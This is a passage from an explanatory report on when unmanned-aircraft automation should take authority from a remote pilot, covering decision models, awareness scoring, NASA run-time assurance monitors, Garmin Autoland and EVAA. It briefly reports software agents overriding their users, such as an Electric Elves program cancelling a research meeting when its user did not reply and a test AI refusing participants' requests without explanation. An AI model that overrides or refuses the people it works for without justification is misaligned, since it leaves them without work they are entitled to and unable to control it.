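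When the waiting time runs out, the allocation agent takes authority from the pilot without asking. This conflicts with a common design principle that the human must always have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the principle should have exceptions, using the example of a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The car's computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the crash with probability

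P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning in time).

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver responding in time, so it can never do worse than a warning at preventing the crash. If the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 98 per cent of failures to brake, automatic braking works in 93 per cent of cases. A warning works in 83 per cent if the driver has an 89 per cent chance of responding in time, and in 48 per cent if that chance is 52 per cent.

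The formula assumes that the computer's two kinds of error are independent and that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them. Independence is doubtful for an unmanned aircraft that gets some of its traffic data from the ground, because a link failure could prevent the computer from detecting another aircraft and from receiving the pilot's command.

A car can also easily detect whether the driver is braking, but an aircraft cannot distinguish a pilot who has sent no command from one whose command is still in transit. A car that brakes when the driver is already braking only slows more sharply, whereas an aircraft that starts to climb just before the pilot's command to turn arrives has two conflicting manoeuvres to reconcile. The aircraft therefore needs a blending rule.

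False alarms are equally likely with a warning and with automatic braking, but braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. The computer could reduce false alarms by deciding later, when it has more information. A later warning would leave the driver less time to respond, but automatic braking doesn't have to allow for a human response. The case for giving the machine authority therefore gets stronger as the deadline approaches.

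People may also be more willing to accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from acting. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept a system that blocked a lane change and could not be overridden. The simulated computer made no errors, so the experiments didn't show whether drivers would still accept automatic braking after several false alarms.

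### Weighing a better decision against delay

The comparison between warning and braking leaves out how much better the human's decision might be and how much harm waiting for it might do. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) includes both in a model for office software. The software, called Electric Elves, was a set of programs that rescheduled meetings and did other chores for about ten researchers. An early version could wait indefinitely for its user to answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, and one program then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied. The limit was the same no matter how bad the program's own decision might be.

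The model has three main inputs: the expected quality of each party's decision, the probability that the human responds by a given time, and the cost of delay. Scerri and colleagues write H(5)A for the strategy of giving the human five minutes and then letting the software decide. For any time limit T, the value of such a strategy is the sum of two parts:

- for each possible response time t up to T, the probability of a response at t × (quality of the human's decision − cost of waiting until t);
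- the probability of no response by T × (quality of the software's decision − cost of waiting until T).

The software should take back control once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. This may never happen. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the human is equally likely to answer in each minute, the comparison never changes, so if the software was right to ask, it has no reason to stop waiting. In a collision encounter, the harm rises steeply at the deadline, so the aircraft should take control before then.

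The software can also accept a disadvantage to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. An aircraft could gain time by slowing down. If the closing speed in the head-on example fell by a tenth with 45 seconds to go, the aircraft would meet about 5 seconds later. Scerri and colleagues find that extra time helps most when the chance of a response is neither very high nor very low. A quick person will probably answer anyway, while a very slow one probably won't answer even with the extra time.

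The Electric Elves monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000. After the developers replaced the fixed limit with decisions calculated from the model, the programs did not repeat their earlier serious mistakes. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, and in 70 per cent of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. When delay was very harmful, the best strategy was usually to give the most capable decision-maker a short time to answer and then take control back. This supports giving the pilot a short time to respond before the aircraft acts, but a cancelled meeting is a far less serious error than a collision.

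### A worked example

Suppose the remote pilot of the cargo aircraft receives an alert with 45 seconds to go. The onboard automation has to act by 23 seconds, so the pilot has 22 seconds to get a command to the aircraft. If response times follow an exponential distribution, the probability that the command arrives in time is

1 − e^(−22 ÷ mean response time).

Going by the NASA simulations, a fast pilot could plausibly average 10 seconds, which gives 89 per cent, and a rather slow one 30 seconds, which gives 52 per cent.

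The alarm itself may be false. Let p be the probability that it is true and q the probability that no command arrives in time, which is 11 per cent for the fast pilot and 48 per cent for the slow one. An unnecessary manoeuvre costs 1 unit, and a real conflict that nobody resolves in time costs 100. The pilot always decides correctly and can cancel a false alarm, and the automation's escape always works. The expected losses are then:

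- if the automation acts at once, (1 − p) × 1;
- if only the pilot may act, p × q × 100;
- if the automation waits until 23 seconds and acts unless the pilot has answered, (1 − p) × q × 1.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Mean response time | Automation acts at once | Only the pilot may act | Automation waits, then acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 s | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 30 s | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
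| 5% | 10 s | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 30 s | 0.95 | 2.40 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 10 s | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 30 s | 0.80 | 9.61 | 0.38 |

Suppose the designer has to choose between immediate automatic action and relying on the pilot alone. With the fast pilot, automatic action is better if the alarm has more than an 8.3 per cent chance of being true. With the slow pilot, the threshold is 2.0 per cent. An alarm that is true 5 per cent of the time therefore justifies waiting for the fast pilot but not for the slow one.

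Waiting until the deadline and then acting always beats acting at once, because the pilot gets a chance to cancel a false alarm and the automation still has time to deal with a true one. It also beats leaving the decision entirely to the pilot, unless fewer than about 1 per cent of alarms are true. This threshold is the same for both pilots because q appears in both formulas and cancels out. With a slower pilot, the automation has to decide at the deadline more often, but it should make the same choice.

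In practice, an escape delayed to wait for the human may have to be sharper than an early one, and it leaves no time for a fallback.

### How far to trust the numbers

The exponential distribution, though convenient, makes an immediate response the most likely one, whereas a real pilot needs a few seconds just to enter a command. If every response takes at least 5 seconds and the mean stays at 10 seconds, the chance of a command in time rises from 89 to 97 per cent, which cuts the risk of a late command by more than two-thirds. With the same minimum and a mean of 30 seconds, the chance of a command in time falls from 52 to 49 per cent.

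The distribution also determines how likely a response still is after a period of silence. After 15 seconds without an answer, the exponential model still gives the fast pilot a 50 per cent chance of responding in the remaining 7. Suppose instead that nine pilots in ten answer within 15 seconds and the tenth has left the desk. The chance of a response within 22 seconds is then 90 per cent, almost the same as before, but after 15 seconds of silence the chance of a response in the remaining 7 is zero. A pilot may also stay silent after judging the alarm to be false, and the automation will treat this as a failure to respond unless the display has a way to reject an alarm.

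Other work can also delay the pilot's response. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which is about software that passes difficult tasks to people, includes the length of the human's queue in the decision. In the example, if the fast pilot must first deal with one other alert that takes the same time on average, the chance of a command in time drops from 89 to 65 per cent. With two alerts ahead, the chance is 38 per cent. The waiting rule for a remote pilot with several aircraft therefore needs to account for the pilot's current workload.

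Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, add the probability that a person who should take over does so. In the simplest version of their model, an override can be worthwhile only if this probability is at least h ÷ (h + a), where h is the human's switching cost and a is the automation's. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 60 per cent. The system can estimate the probability from how often the person has intervened before, but serious conflicts are rare, so it may have few cases to learn from.

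Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor changing height. Its total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human always had control and 45.6 when the automation did. A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the error in height and speed exceeded a limit, had the highest total cost, at 55.3. The test was very different from an air encounter, though. Each run lasted 3 seconds, and they set the human's changing willingness to intervene by hand.

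The alarm's reliability is just as easy to get wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan use the probability of an alarm given a real danger, but the expected-loss calculation requires the probability of a real danger given an alarm. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real conflicts and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless encounters. If one encounter in a thousand is a real conflict, only about 9 per cent of the system's alarms are true.

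That percentage may also change during a flight if errors come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that, for AI coding agents, a record of earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. They then used simulations to work out when a person should take back control, assuming that the person sees each error promptly. Aircraft alarms may not cluster in the same way, but a designer who assumes constant reliability should check whether they do.

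Even with perfect probabilities, someone must choose the penalty for each outcome. If the penalty for an unresolved conflict is 1,000 times that for an unnecessary manoeuvre, the automation should act at the deadline when the alarm has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. If it is 10 times as large, the threshold is 9 per cent. The example assigns no penalty to alerts, whereas *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns separate penalties to interrupting a person and to the time the answer takes. An operator with one pilot for many aircraft might set those penalties high to protect the pilot's attention. A controller might set a higher penalty for unexpected manoeuvres, since each one can create a new conflict with other traffic.

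## Judging whether an agent is fit to act: awareness and component health

The worked example assumed that the pilot always decides correctly and that the automation's escape always works. In a real encounter, either may have wrong or outdated information, equipment may have failed, or the pilot may be looking elsewhere. If authority goes to whichever agent still has time to act, that agent can be unfit to use it. The system therefore has to judge during the flight, within seconds, whether each agent is fit to act.

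### Scoring what an agent knows

Situational awareness consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Because software cannot observe a pilot's understanding, an awareness score has to rely on which data reach each agent, how old the data are and whether a human shows signs of attention.

The age of the data matters because other aircraft turn. If the light aircraft in the head-on encounter flies at 120 knots and begins an ordinary turn of 3 degrees per second, a display that projects its last known path in a straight line shows the aircraft in the wrong place.

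| Age of the data | Sideways error |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m |
| 5 s | 40 m |
| 10 s | 160 m |
| 20 s | 590 m |

Half a second of satellite delay hardly matters here, but a display that froze 20 seconds ago could hide an impending collision. A frozen display may look normal, so the software has to check the time stamp on each message instead of relying on the pilot to notice.

Averaging the parts of the score can favour the wrong agent. Suppose the system rates data completeness, data freshness and the person's attention from 0 to 1. A remote pilot with complete, fresh data who has not touched the controls for ten minutes might score 1, 1 and 0.2. A controller with a slower radar picture and other traffic to handle might score 0.7 on all three. The pilot has the higher average, 0.73, although fresh data don't help someone who isn't looking at them. Comparing each agent's lowest rating instead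 favours the controller, by 0.7 to 0.2.

The score also has to be specific to the hazard, because an agent can be the best informed about one conflict and unaware of another. For example, the controller knows the flight plans of nearby traffic, but only the onboard sensors may be able to detect a light aircraft without a transponder.

### Measuring a person's awareness

In a simulator, researchers can freeze the scenario, blank the screens, ask the pilot where the other aircraft are and what they will do next, and compare the answers with the simulator's record. This doesn't work in flight, because nobody can stop the aircraft and the questions would distract the pilot. There is also no complete record to check the answers against, and an onboard system that had one would have little need to ask the pilot about the traffic.

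The measurement can be rough even in a simulator, as a Georgia Tech study shows. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had volunteers search for enemy ships from a mock aircraft cabin while an "AI pilot" flew. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers the 27 with complete data. Only one held a pilot's licence, and 22 had never flown an aircraft.

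Each participant flew eight scenarios, which combined two workloads with four kinds of AI behaviour. The easier scenarios had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the harder ones had 20 ships at 15 knots. The AI behaved in one of these ways:

- **Waypoint:** it flew a search pattern but went at once wherever the participant clicked.
- **Collaborative:** it treated a click as a request and could refuse without giving a reason.
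- **Collision avoidance:** it steered around the range of the ships' weapons, even on the way to a point the participant had chosen.
- **Search optimization:** it suggested a better search pattern when asked, which the participant could accept or reject.

After each scenario, the participant answered one question, such as how many ships of a certain type had appeared. The share of correct answers fell from 79 per cent at the lower workload to 61 per cent at the higher one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants scored highest with the collaborative AI at the lower workload and with search optimization at the higher one. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that people should take part in decisions when the pace increases, because search optimization made participants evaluate the AI's proposals. If they are right, a remote pilot should not be left only to watch when the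 workload is high.

Participants found the collaborative AI the most frustrating and blamed this on the unexplained refusals. In the debriefs, they said they trusted the AI much more when it avoided the ships' weapons by itself, but the statistical results did not strongly support this.

One right-or-wrong question gives little information about a particular person at a particular moment. The questions also tested perception and understanding but not prediction, which matters most in a collision encounter. Awareness was not significantly related to how long the missions took or how much damage the aircraft suffered. Such a score can be used to compare two displays across many people, but it is too weak a basis for deciding whether one pilot should keep authority.

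Heart rate is easier to record in flight than answers to questions. But in this study, the variation in participants' heartbeats showed no clear relationship with workload, even though they reported much higher mental demand and effort in the hard scenarios. The remaining signs of attention are control inputs, eye movements and replies to prompts. A reply shows that the pilot is awake, but a pilot can reply without having noticed the light aircraft.

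### Checking the equipment

Component health is easier to measure than awareness, since a failed motor or battery usually produces an abnormal reading. Sensor faults are harder to detect because a faulty sensor can send a plausible but false value. Designers protect against this mainly by installing several sensors for the same quantity, comparing readings that should be consistent, and attaching an integrity flag to the data, which marks a value as unreliable or missing. If two sensors disagree, the system can tell that one is wrong but not which one, whereas with three it can follow the two that agree.

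The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. But MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down when this angle became too large, used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

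The same fault made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening, because it triggered a false stall warning and corrupted the speed and altitude readings on the captain's side. Boeing had designed an alert for a disagreement between the two sensors, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This is acceptable because the pilots can fly without MCAS. When an unmanned aircraft loses its link, its remote pilot can't take over, so the aircraft may need a third sensor or another way to work out which reading is right.

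Extra sensors help less when one cause can affect all of them. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000. If the faults are independent, two of the three will fail together on about one flight in 33 million. If one fault in a hundred affects all three, for example because of ice or a repeated maintenance error, they will fail together on about one flight in a million, and these shared faults will account for nearly all of the risk of multiple failures.

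Radio interference can be such a cause. In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington received collision alerts when no other aircraft was nearby. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in a radio band that TCAS uses. If he was right, the TCAS units were not broken, and a check of their internal health would have found no fault.

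Interference with satellite navigation can affect several agents at once. A notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *UK warns aircraft about GNSS interference. Lists poss impacts* (2024), lists false terrain warnings, inconsistent positions on the navigation display and inaccurate TCAS traffic information among the possible effects. The interference can also disable the broadcasts an aircraft uses to report its position. A system that checks each agent separately may therefore detect several minor problems but miss their common cause.

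### NASA's flights with an onboard risk monitor

NASA combined many of these checks on a drone with eight motors. Ancel, Young and colleagues presented the design in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (2022). The design is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simpler, better-tested monitor can override a complex controller, in this case a commercial autopilot.

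About once a second, a Bayesian network converts sensor readings into probabilities of events such as losing navigation, the command link or control of the drone. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each junction. Experts on the NASA team supplied the probabilities for navigation loss and loss of control. If a reading is not updated in time, the network reports missing data instead of recommending an action.

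For a loss of control, the software also predicts where the drone would fall and how likely it would be to seriously injure or kill someone there. It takes into account the number of people below and whether a roof would protect them. If the probability of losing control is between 10 and 50 per cent, the response depends on the probability of a casualty:

- below 25 per cent, the drone continues;
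- from 25 to 75 per cent, it flies to an assigned landing site;
- from 75 per cent, it lands immediately.

If the probability of losing control is 50 per cent or more, the drone lands immediately, whoever is below.

A second function works out its own response from the same data and compares it with the recommendation. If they differ, the second function's response takes precedence. The comparison can expose an error in the logic, but not a false sensor reading, since both functions receive it. Another monitor then checks that the autopilot, in its present state, can carry out the chosen response.

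The team tested the network on the ground with 92 combinations of readings, and the first run exposed a design error. They corrected it and repeated all the cases successfully. In March 2022 they flew the drone over a virtual city, with the monitor's commands disconnected from the autopilot. From partway through the flight, the monitor kept recommending an immediate landing because its estimate of the remaining battery life had fallen below a limit. The team had adjusted the limits to trigger such responses, but Ancel and colleagues note that the battery estimate was also noisy and still needed calibration. If the commands had been connected, a poor battery estimate could have ended an otherwise safe flight.

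Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, reported the full campaign in 2024. The monitor only recorded its decisions on 61 flights, and on 54 later ones it could command the autopilot. These were its main rules:

| Hazard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too much uncertainty in position | Land immediately |
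| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Lost link to the pilot's radio control | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to the assigned landing site |
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |

When several hazards occurred together, landing immediately took priority over flying to the landing site, and both took priority over hovering. After each response, the pilot used a switch to disconnect the monitor from the autopilot, recover, and continue the flight to the next hazard.

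On one flight, the drone hovered twice near virtual buildings. It then approached a virtual crowd and correctly turned towards its landing site despite a simultaneous recommendation to hover. When the drone was over a denser crowd, in a narrow gap between two buildings, the monitor ordered an immediate landing, and the pilot took over within seconds. The priorities worked as intended, but landing there could have brought the drone down among the people the rule was meant to protect.

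On another flight, the radio link to the ground station weakened briefly. The autopilot's built-in safety function, which is separate from NASA's monitor, turned the drone towards a landing site. The pilot switched to a hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. Later, the monitor detected a low battery and recommended landing immediately. The pilot hovered instead, had the ground-station operator confirm the reading, and flew the drone back towards its launch point before landing. A person with more information could choose a better landing place, but only because the battery had enough charge left to allow time for the check.

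These flights show that the monitor can select and trigger the planned response in real time, but they are much weaker evidence that it can recognize real failures. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the team never disabled the drone's motors or autopilot, to avoid damaging it. Instead, they entered a constant high wind speed, which kept the estimated probability of losing control high throughout. There was also no backup flight controller, so if the autopilot had failed, the monitor would have sent its commands to the failed unit. Ancel and colleagues accept that the tests "did not achieve full validation".

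### Taking over from a silent pilot

Some conventional aircraft already carry systems that check whether the pilot is fit to act. Most were designed for a loss of cabin pressure, which can make the crew pass out from lack of oxygen. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international controllers' federation, describes three such systems.

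| System | What activates it | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault Automatic Descent Mode | Low cabin pressure above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on | Turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet |
| Airbus Automatic Emergency Descent | No response within 15 seconds of a pressure alert | Descends, usually to about 10,000 feet, either straight ahead or about 3 nautical miles to the right of its route |
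| Garmin Autoland | A button, or signs that the pilot is not responding | Chooses an airport, flies there and lands |

Garmin's system has several automatic triggers. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can detect erratic flying, stabilize the aircraft and then check whether the pilot responds. It makes the same check after an automatic emergency descent. IFATCA adds that manufacturers can set it to activate after a long period without pilot input. An automatic activation leaves two minutes to cancel before the system takes control, and the pilot can disconnect it at any time afterwards.

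All of these triggers activate when a pilot does not respond, on the assumption that the pilot is incapacitated. That assumption is reasonable when the cabin has lost pressure, but weaker for a remote pilot, who may have lost the link or dismissed a false alarm.

The first emergency landing by Garmin's system shows that the guess can be wrong even when the outcome is good. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically. They were conscious and could have disconnected it, but they faced icing, cloud, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure. The aircraft's operator said the pilots chose to leave the system on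 and monitor it, partly because its control was all-or-nothing. The King Air landed safely near Denver.

The tower nevertheless heard an automated voice announce "pilot incapacitation", the runway and the expected landing time. The controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio and was in an emergency, then cleared the King Air to land on any runway in case the crew could hear. Another pilot in the area had heard one of the crew, apparently through an oxygen mask, report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency. An FAA statement quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* says only that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control before the landing.

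Garmin called the landing the first use of Autoland in an emergency, according to Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*. IFATCA describes an earlier activation outside tests, in a Cirrus jet that struck an unidentified object on approach near Austin, Texas, in September 2024. Autoland activated twice for 10 seconds, and the pilot landed the aircraft. The system is now in more than 2,500 aircraft, according to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one real-world activation. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked half the time would have an even chance of the same record.

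Controllers learn of an activation mainly from the transponder code 7700, which indicates only that there is an emergency, and from the automated voice. Garmin's system speaks on the active frequency and on the emergency frequency, but many controllers do not or cannot listen to the emergency frequency. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) informed controllers and pilots about the system, but IFATCA points out that ICAO has no standard for the wording of these messages or the behaviour of the aircraft. A controller may therefore have to clear traffic to the left for one manufacturer's system and to the right for another's. IFATCA also reports that a European project on automatic landings had not planned a way for the aircraft to repeat a message when a controller asks, although the messages repeat automatically.

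In the King Air's case, a message to the tower such as "Cabin pressure lost, automatic landing engaged, pilot status unknown" would have been more accurate, because the system could detect those events but could not diagnose the pilot's condition.

### Who checks the monitor

A monitor that judges the other agents can fail too, and a second monitor to check it would also need checking. NASA therefore makes the monitor simpler than the autopilot and tests it more thoroughly, though some parts were tested less strictly than others. Ancel and colleagues state that the function that keeps the drone inside its permitted area met NASA's standard for safety-critical software, but that the team used a lower, non-safety-critical standard to develop the risk assessment and the function that selects a response.

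Adding monitors also creates more ways to remove a healthy agent. Suppose the onboard automation fails on one flight in 10,000, and a monitor wrongly declares it unfit on one flight in 1,000. The monitor will then remove working automation about ten times as often as the automation fails. Adding a second monitor with the same error rate that can disqualify the automation on its own nearly doubles false removals if the two monitors' errors are independent. Requiring both monitors to agree reduces false removals but misses more real failures.

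Copies of a monitor in different places may also give different results. *In-Time Safety Assurance Systems for Emerging Autonomous Flight Operations* (Young, Quach and colleagues, 2018) proposes running such functions on the aircraft, at the ground station and at outside data providers, probably with different update rates and forecast periods. The ground station could therefore still report the aircraft as healthy for several seconds after the onboard monitor has found a fault.

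An agent's reported confidence isn't enough to judge whether it is fit to act, because the agent usually calculates that confidence from the same data as its decision. If a false satellite signal is strong and steady, the receiver can report excellent reception while giving the wrong position. MCAS likewise used only one reading, so nothing in its data indicated a conflict.

A vote among the agents can fail for the same reason. Suppose the light aircraft ahead transmits an altitude 1,000 feet higher than its true one. The controller's radar display and the collision-avoidance function both take the altitude from its transponder, so both show a safe gap. The remote pilot sees the aircraft straight ahead on an onboard camera, but is outvoted two to one despite having the only independent evidence. The system should count separate sources of information instead of agents, and in this case treat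 the altitude as doubtful until another sensor, such as the unmanned aircraft's own radar, confirms it.

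## How the aircraft ranks its safety functions and when a pilot can override them

Two safety functions can command opposite manoeuvres even when every function on board is working properly and has good data. Ground avoidance may command a climb while traffic avoidance commands a descent, and the pilot may want neither. Run-time assurance, which NASA used in its tests with the eight-motor drone, is the main method for deciding when a safety function may take over. An aircraft with several safety functions also needs a rule for choosing among them.

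### One monitor and one backup

Run-time assurance puts a filter between the aircraft's controls and the person or program flying it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a basic version that works as follows:

1. The complex controller issues a command. It may be a human pilot, a route planner or a neural network.
2. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with a safety boundary.
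3. While the aircraft is well inside the boundary, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. When the aircraft is about to cross the boundary, the switch disconnects the complex controller and connects a backup controller, which flies a simple manoeuvre such as a pull-up.
5. Once the danger has passed, the switch gives control back.

The safety guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so a manufacturer can update a neural network without verifying those three parts again. Hobbs and colleagues add that the method is meant to increase confidence in a controller, but that the controller must still be somewhat trustworthy on its own.

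The switching boundary must be far enough from the danger for the aircraft to react and stop. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × braking), or 10 metres, so at 8 metres from the wall no command can prevent a collision. If the monitor and motors need 0.3 seconds to react, the drone travels another 3 metres before it starts braking, so the boundary must be at least 13 metres from the wall.

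An engineer can calculate such a boundary before the flight and store it on board. This takes little computing power in the air, but the calculation becomes intractable for an aircraft with many changing variables. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, from the aircraft's current state, and trigger it when the simulated path only just stays clear. The path must end in a state that the aircraft can hold indefinitely. A drone can stop and hover, while an aeroplane might need to circle in clear air. Errors in the simulation grow with the length of the path.

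The designer must also choose when the switch returns control to the pilot. If it does this as soon as the aircraft is back inside the boundary, a pilot who is still commanding a dive will immediately trigger the backup again. The aircraft then alternates rapidly between the pilot's commands and the backup's, which can wear out its actuators. The designer can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, for example that the aircraft is on a collision-free course or that a person has checked the fault, but the pilot then waits longer to regain control.

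### The ASTM standard

ASTM International published F3269, its standard practice for such designs, in October 2017. A working group wrote it to bound the flight behaviour of autonomous unmanned aircraft, drawing on research by NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes the standard as separating the untrusted complex function from four trusted parts: an input manager that handles the sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery controller. The standard specifies this structure but leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the developer.

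Hook and Skoog change this structure for a highly autonomous aircraft. They use several monitors and replace the input manager with an integrity manager, which checks the health of each part and whether the data are consistent. A second switch determines what happens when those checks fail, so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency. They also split the recovery controller, so that a monitor only requests a type of manoeuvre and separate software translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot.

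### NASA's "Moral Compass"

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) has a separate monitor for each task, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft or staying inside a geofence, a boundary in the airspace that the aircraft may not cross. Mark Skoog, who led the work, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor for every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it supervises. He compared the use of separate monitors to a pilot looking at the terrain, then at the traffic.

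Only one monitor can control the aircraft at a time. Each monitor calculates the consequence of being refused control, and a central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the one with the highest consequence. The Moral Compass only compares numbers, and the moral judgement is in the "rules of behaviour", which set the weight of each consequence. Skoog stresses that the architecture does not fix these weights. A regulator or whoever has authority over the airspace could supply them, and they could differ between a desert and a city.

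NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks human safety first, then property, then the mission. Avoiding an aircraft with people on board may therefore require the loss of the unmanned aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* accordingly classes a collision in the air as a loss of life and a collision with the ground as a loss of property. Loss of normal separation from other aircraft ranks below both and is classed as a matter of behaviour.

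Those classes suit an unmanned aircraft over empty land. If the aircraft were over a town or carrying passengers, hitting the ground would also kill people, so the same monitor would need a different weight.

### When three functions want three manoeuvres

Suppose the unmanned cargo aircraft is flying along a valley toward a ridge. A light aircraft carrying two people is approaching from the left and slightly above. The valley is open to the right, but a geofence closes off that side to protect wildlife. Ground avoidance calls for a climb, traffic avoidance for a descent and the geofence function for a left turn.

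In this illustrative case, the loss is 1,000 for a mid-air collision, 10 for the destruction of the unmanned aircraft alone and 1 for a geofence violation.

| Manoeuvre | Light aircraft | Terrain | Geofence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Collision | Clear | Respected | 1,000 |
| Descend | Clear | Crash | Respected | 10 |
| Turn left | Collision | Clear | Respected | 1,000 |
| Turn right | Clear | Clear | Violated | 1 |

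Traffic avoidance has the highest consequence, so it gets control and commands the descent. The two people survive, but the cargo aircraft hits the ground. A right turn would have saved both aircraft and only disturbed some animals. Control therefore cannot depend only on which function is most important, because that function's preferred manoeuvre may be needlessly bad for the others.

The system can avoid this if each function also reports which manoeuvres it rules out. Traffic avoidance rules out the climb and the left turn, and ground avoidance rules out the descent. That leaves the right turn, and the geofence function has to give way because breaching the geofence has the least serious consequence. A diagram of EVAA's second phase in Skoog's presentation includes such a list, labelled "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence". The list helps only if the functions consider enough manoeuvres.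 A traffic function limited to climbs and descents, like TCAS II, would never suggest the right turn.

The table also treats every outcome as certain. With these weights, a 1 per cent chance of a mid-air collision is as bad as the certain loss of the cargo aircraft, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A strict ranking that ignored probability would crash the aircraft to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of collision. If the expected loss from traffic wavered between 9 and 11 while the loss from terrain stayed at 10, control would keep switching between the two monitors and the aircraft would alternate between descending and climbing. A designer can prevent this by requiring a clear difference in expected loss before control switches.

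The harm from crossing a geofence depends on what it protects. If a full stadium lies on the other side, crossing the geofence could be worse than losing the aircraft.

### What NASA and Shield AI have flown

NASA began flying EVAA on a small drone in May 2017. In one test, the drone's route conflicted with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, and EVAA passed control between route following, ground avoidance and the geofence function. Skoog's presentation lists this among the project's accomplishments but doesn't give the number of runs or any measured distances. The test also didn't include the kind of conflict with other traffic that makes the valley case difficult.

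The next phase was a joint project with the US Department of Defense and the FAA. NASA planned four software versions. The first only read the sensors, and the second let an operator start an avoidance manoeuvre with a switch. The third was to add automatic avoidance of terrain and aircraft, and the fourth was to add functions such as forced landing, geofencing and health monitoring. When the pandemic stopped flight tests, the team connected the EVAA hardware to a commercial flight simulator. An engineer flew with a joystick at home, and EVAA interrupted when it detected a hazard. NASA described tests on a 120-pound drone, the HQ-90, as the next step, and in May 2021 Aviation Week still expected flight tests later that year.

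The company Shield AI has since adopted the approach for Hivemind, its software for flying military aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes the project, in which Shield AI and a firm led by Skoog are building a system with several monitors, following the 2021 edition of F3269. They flew parts of the system three times in 2025.

| Month | Aircraft | Test |
|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 | Ground avoidance issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
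| August | Believer, a remote-controlled aircraft | Hivemind steered towards simulated terrain, and ground avoidance intervened |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | Staying well clear of traffic in four types of encounter, then traffic and terrain together |

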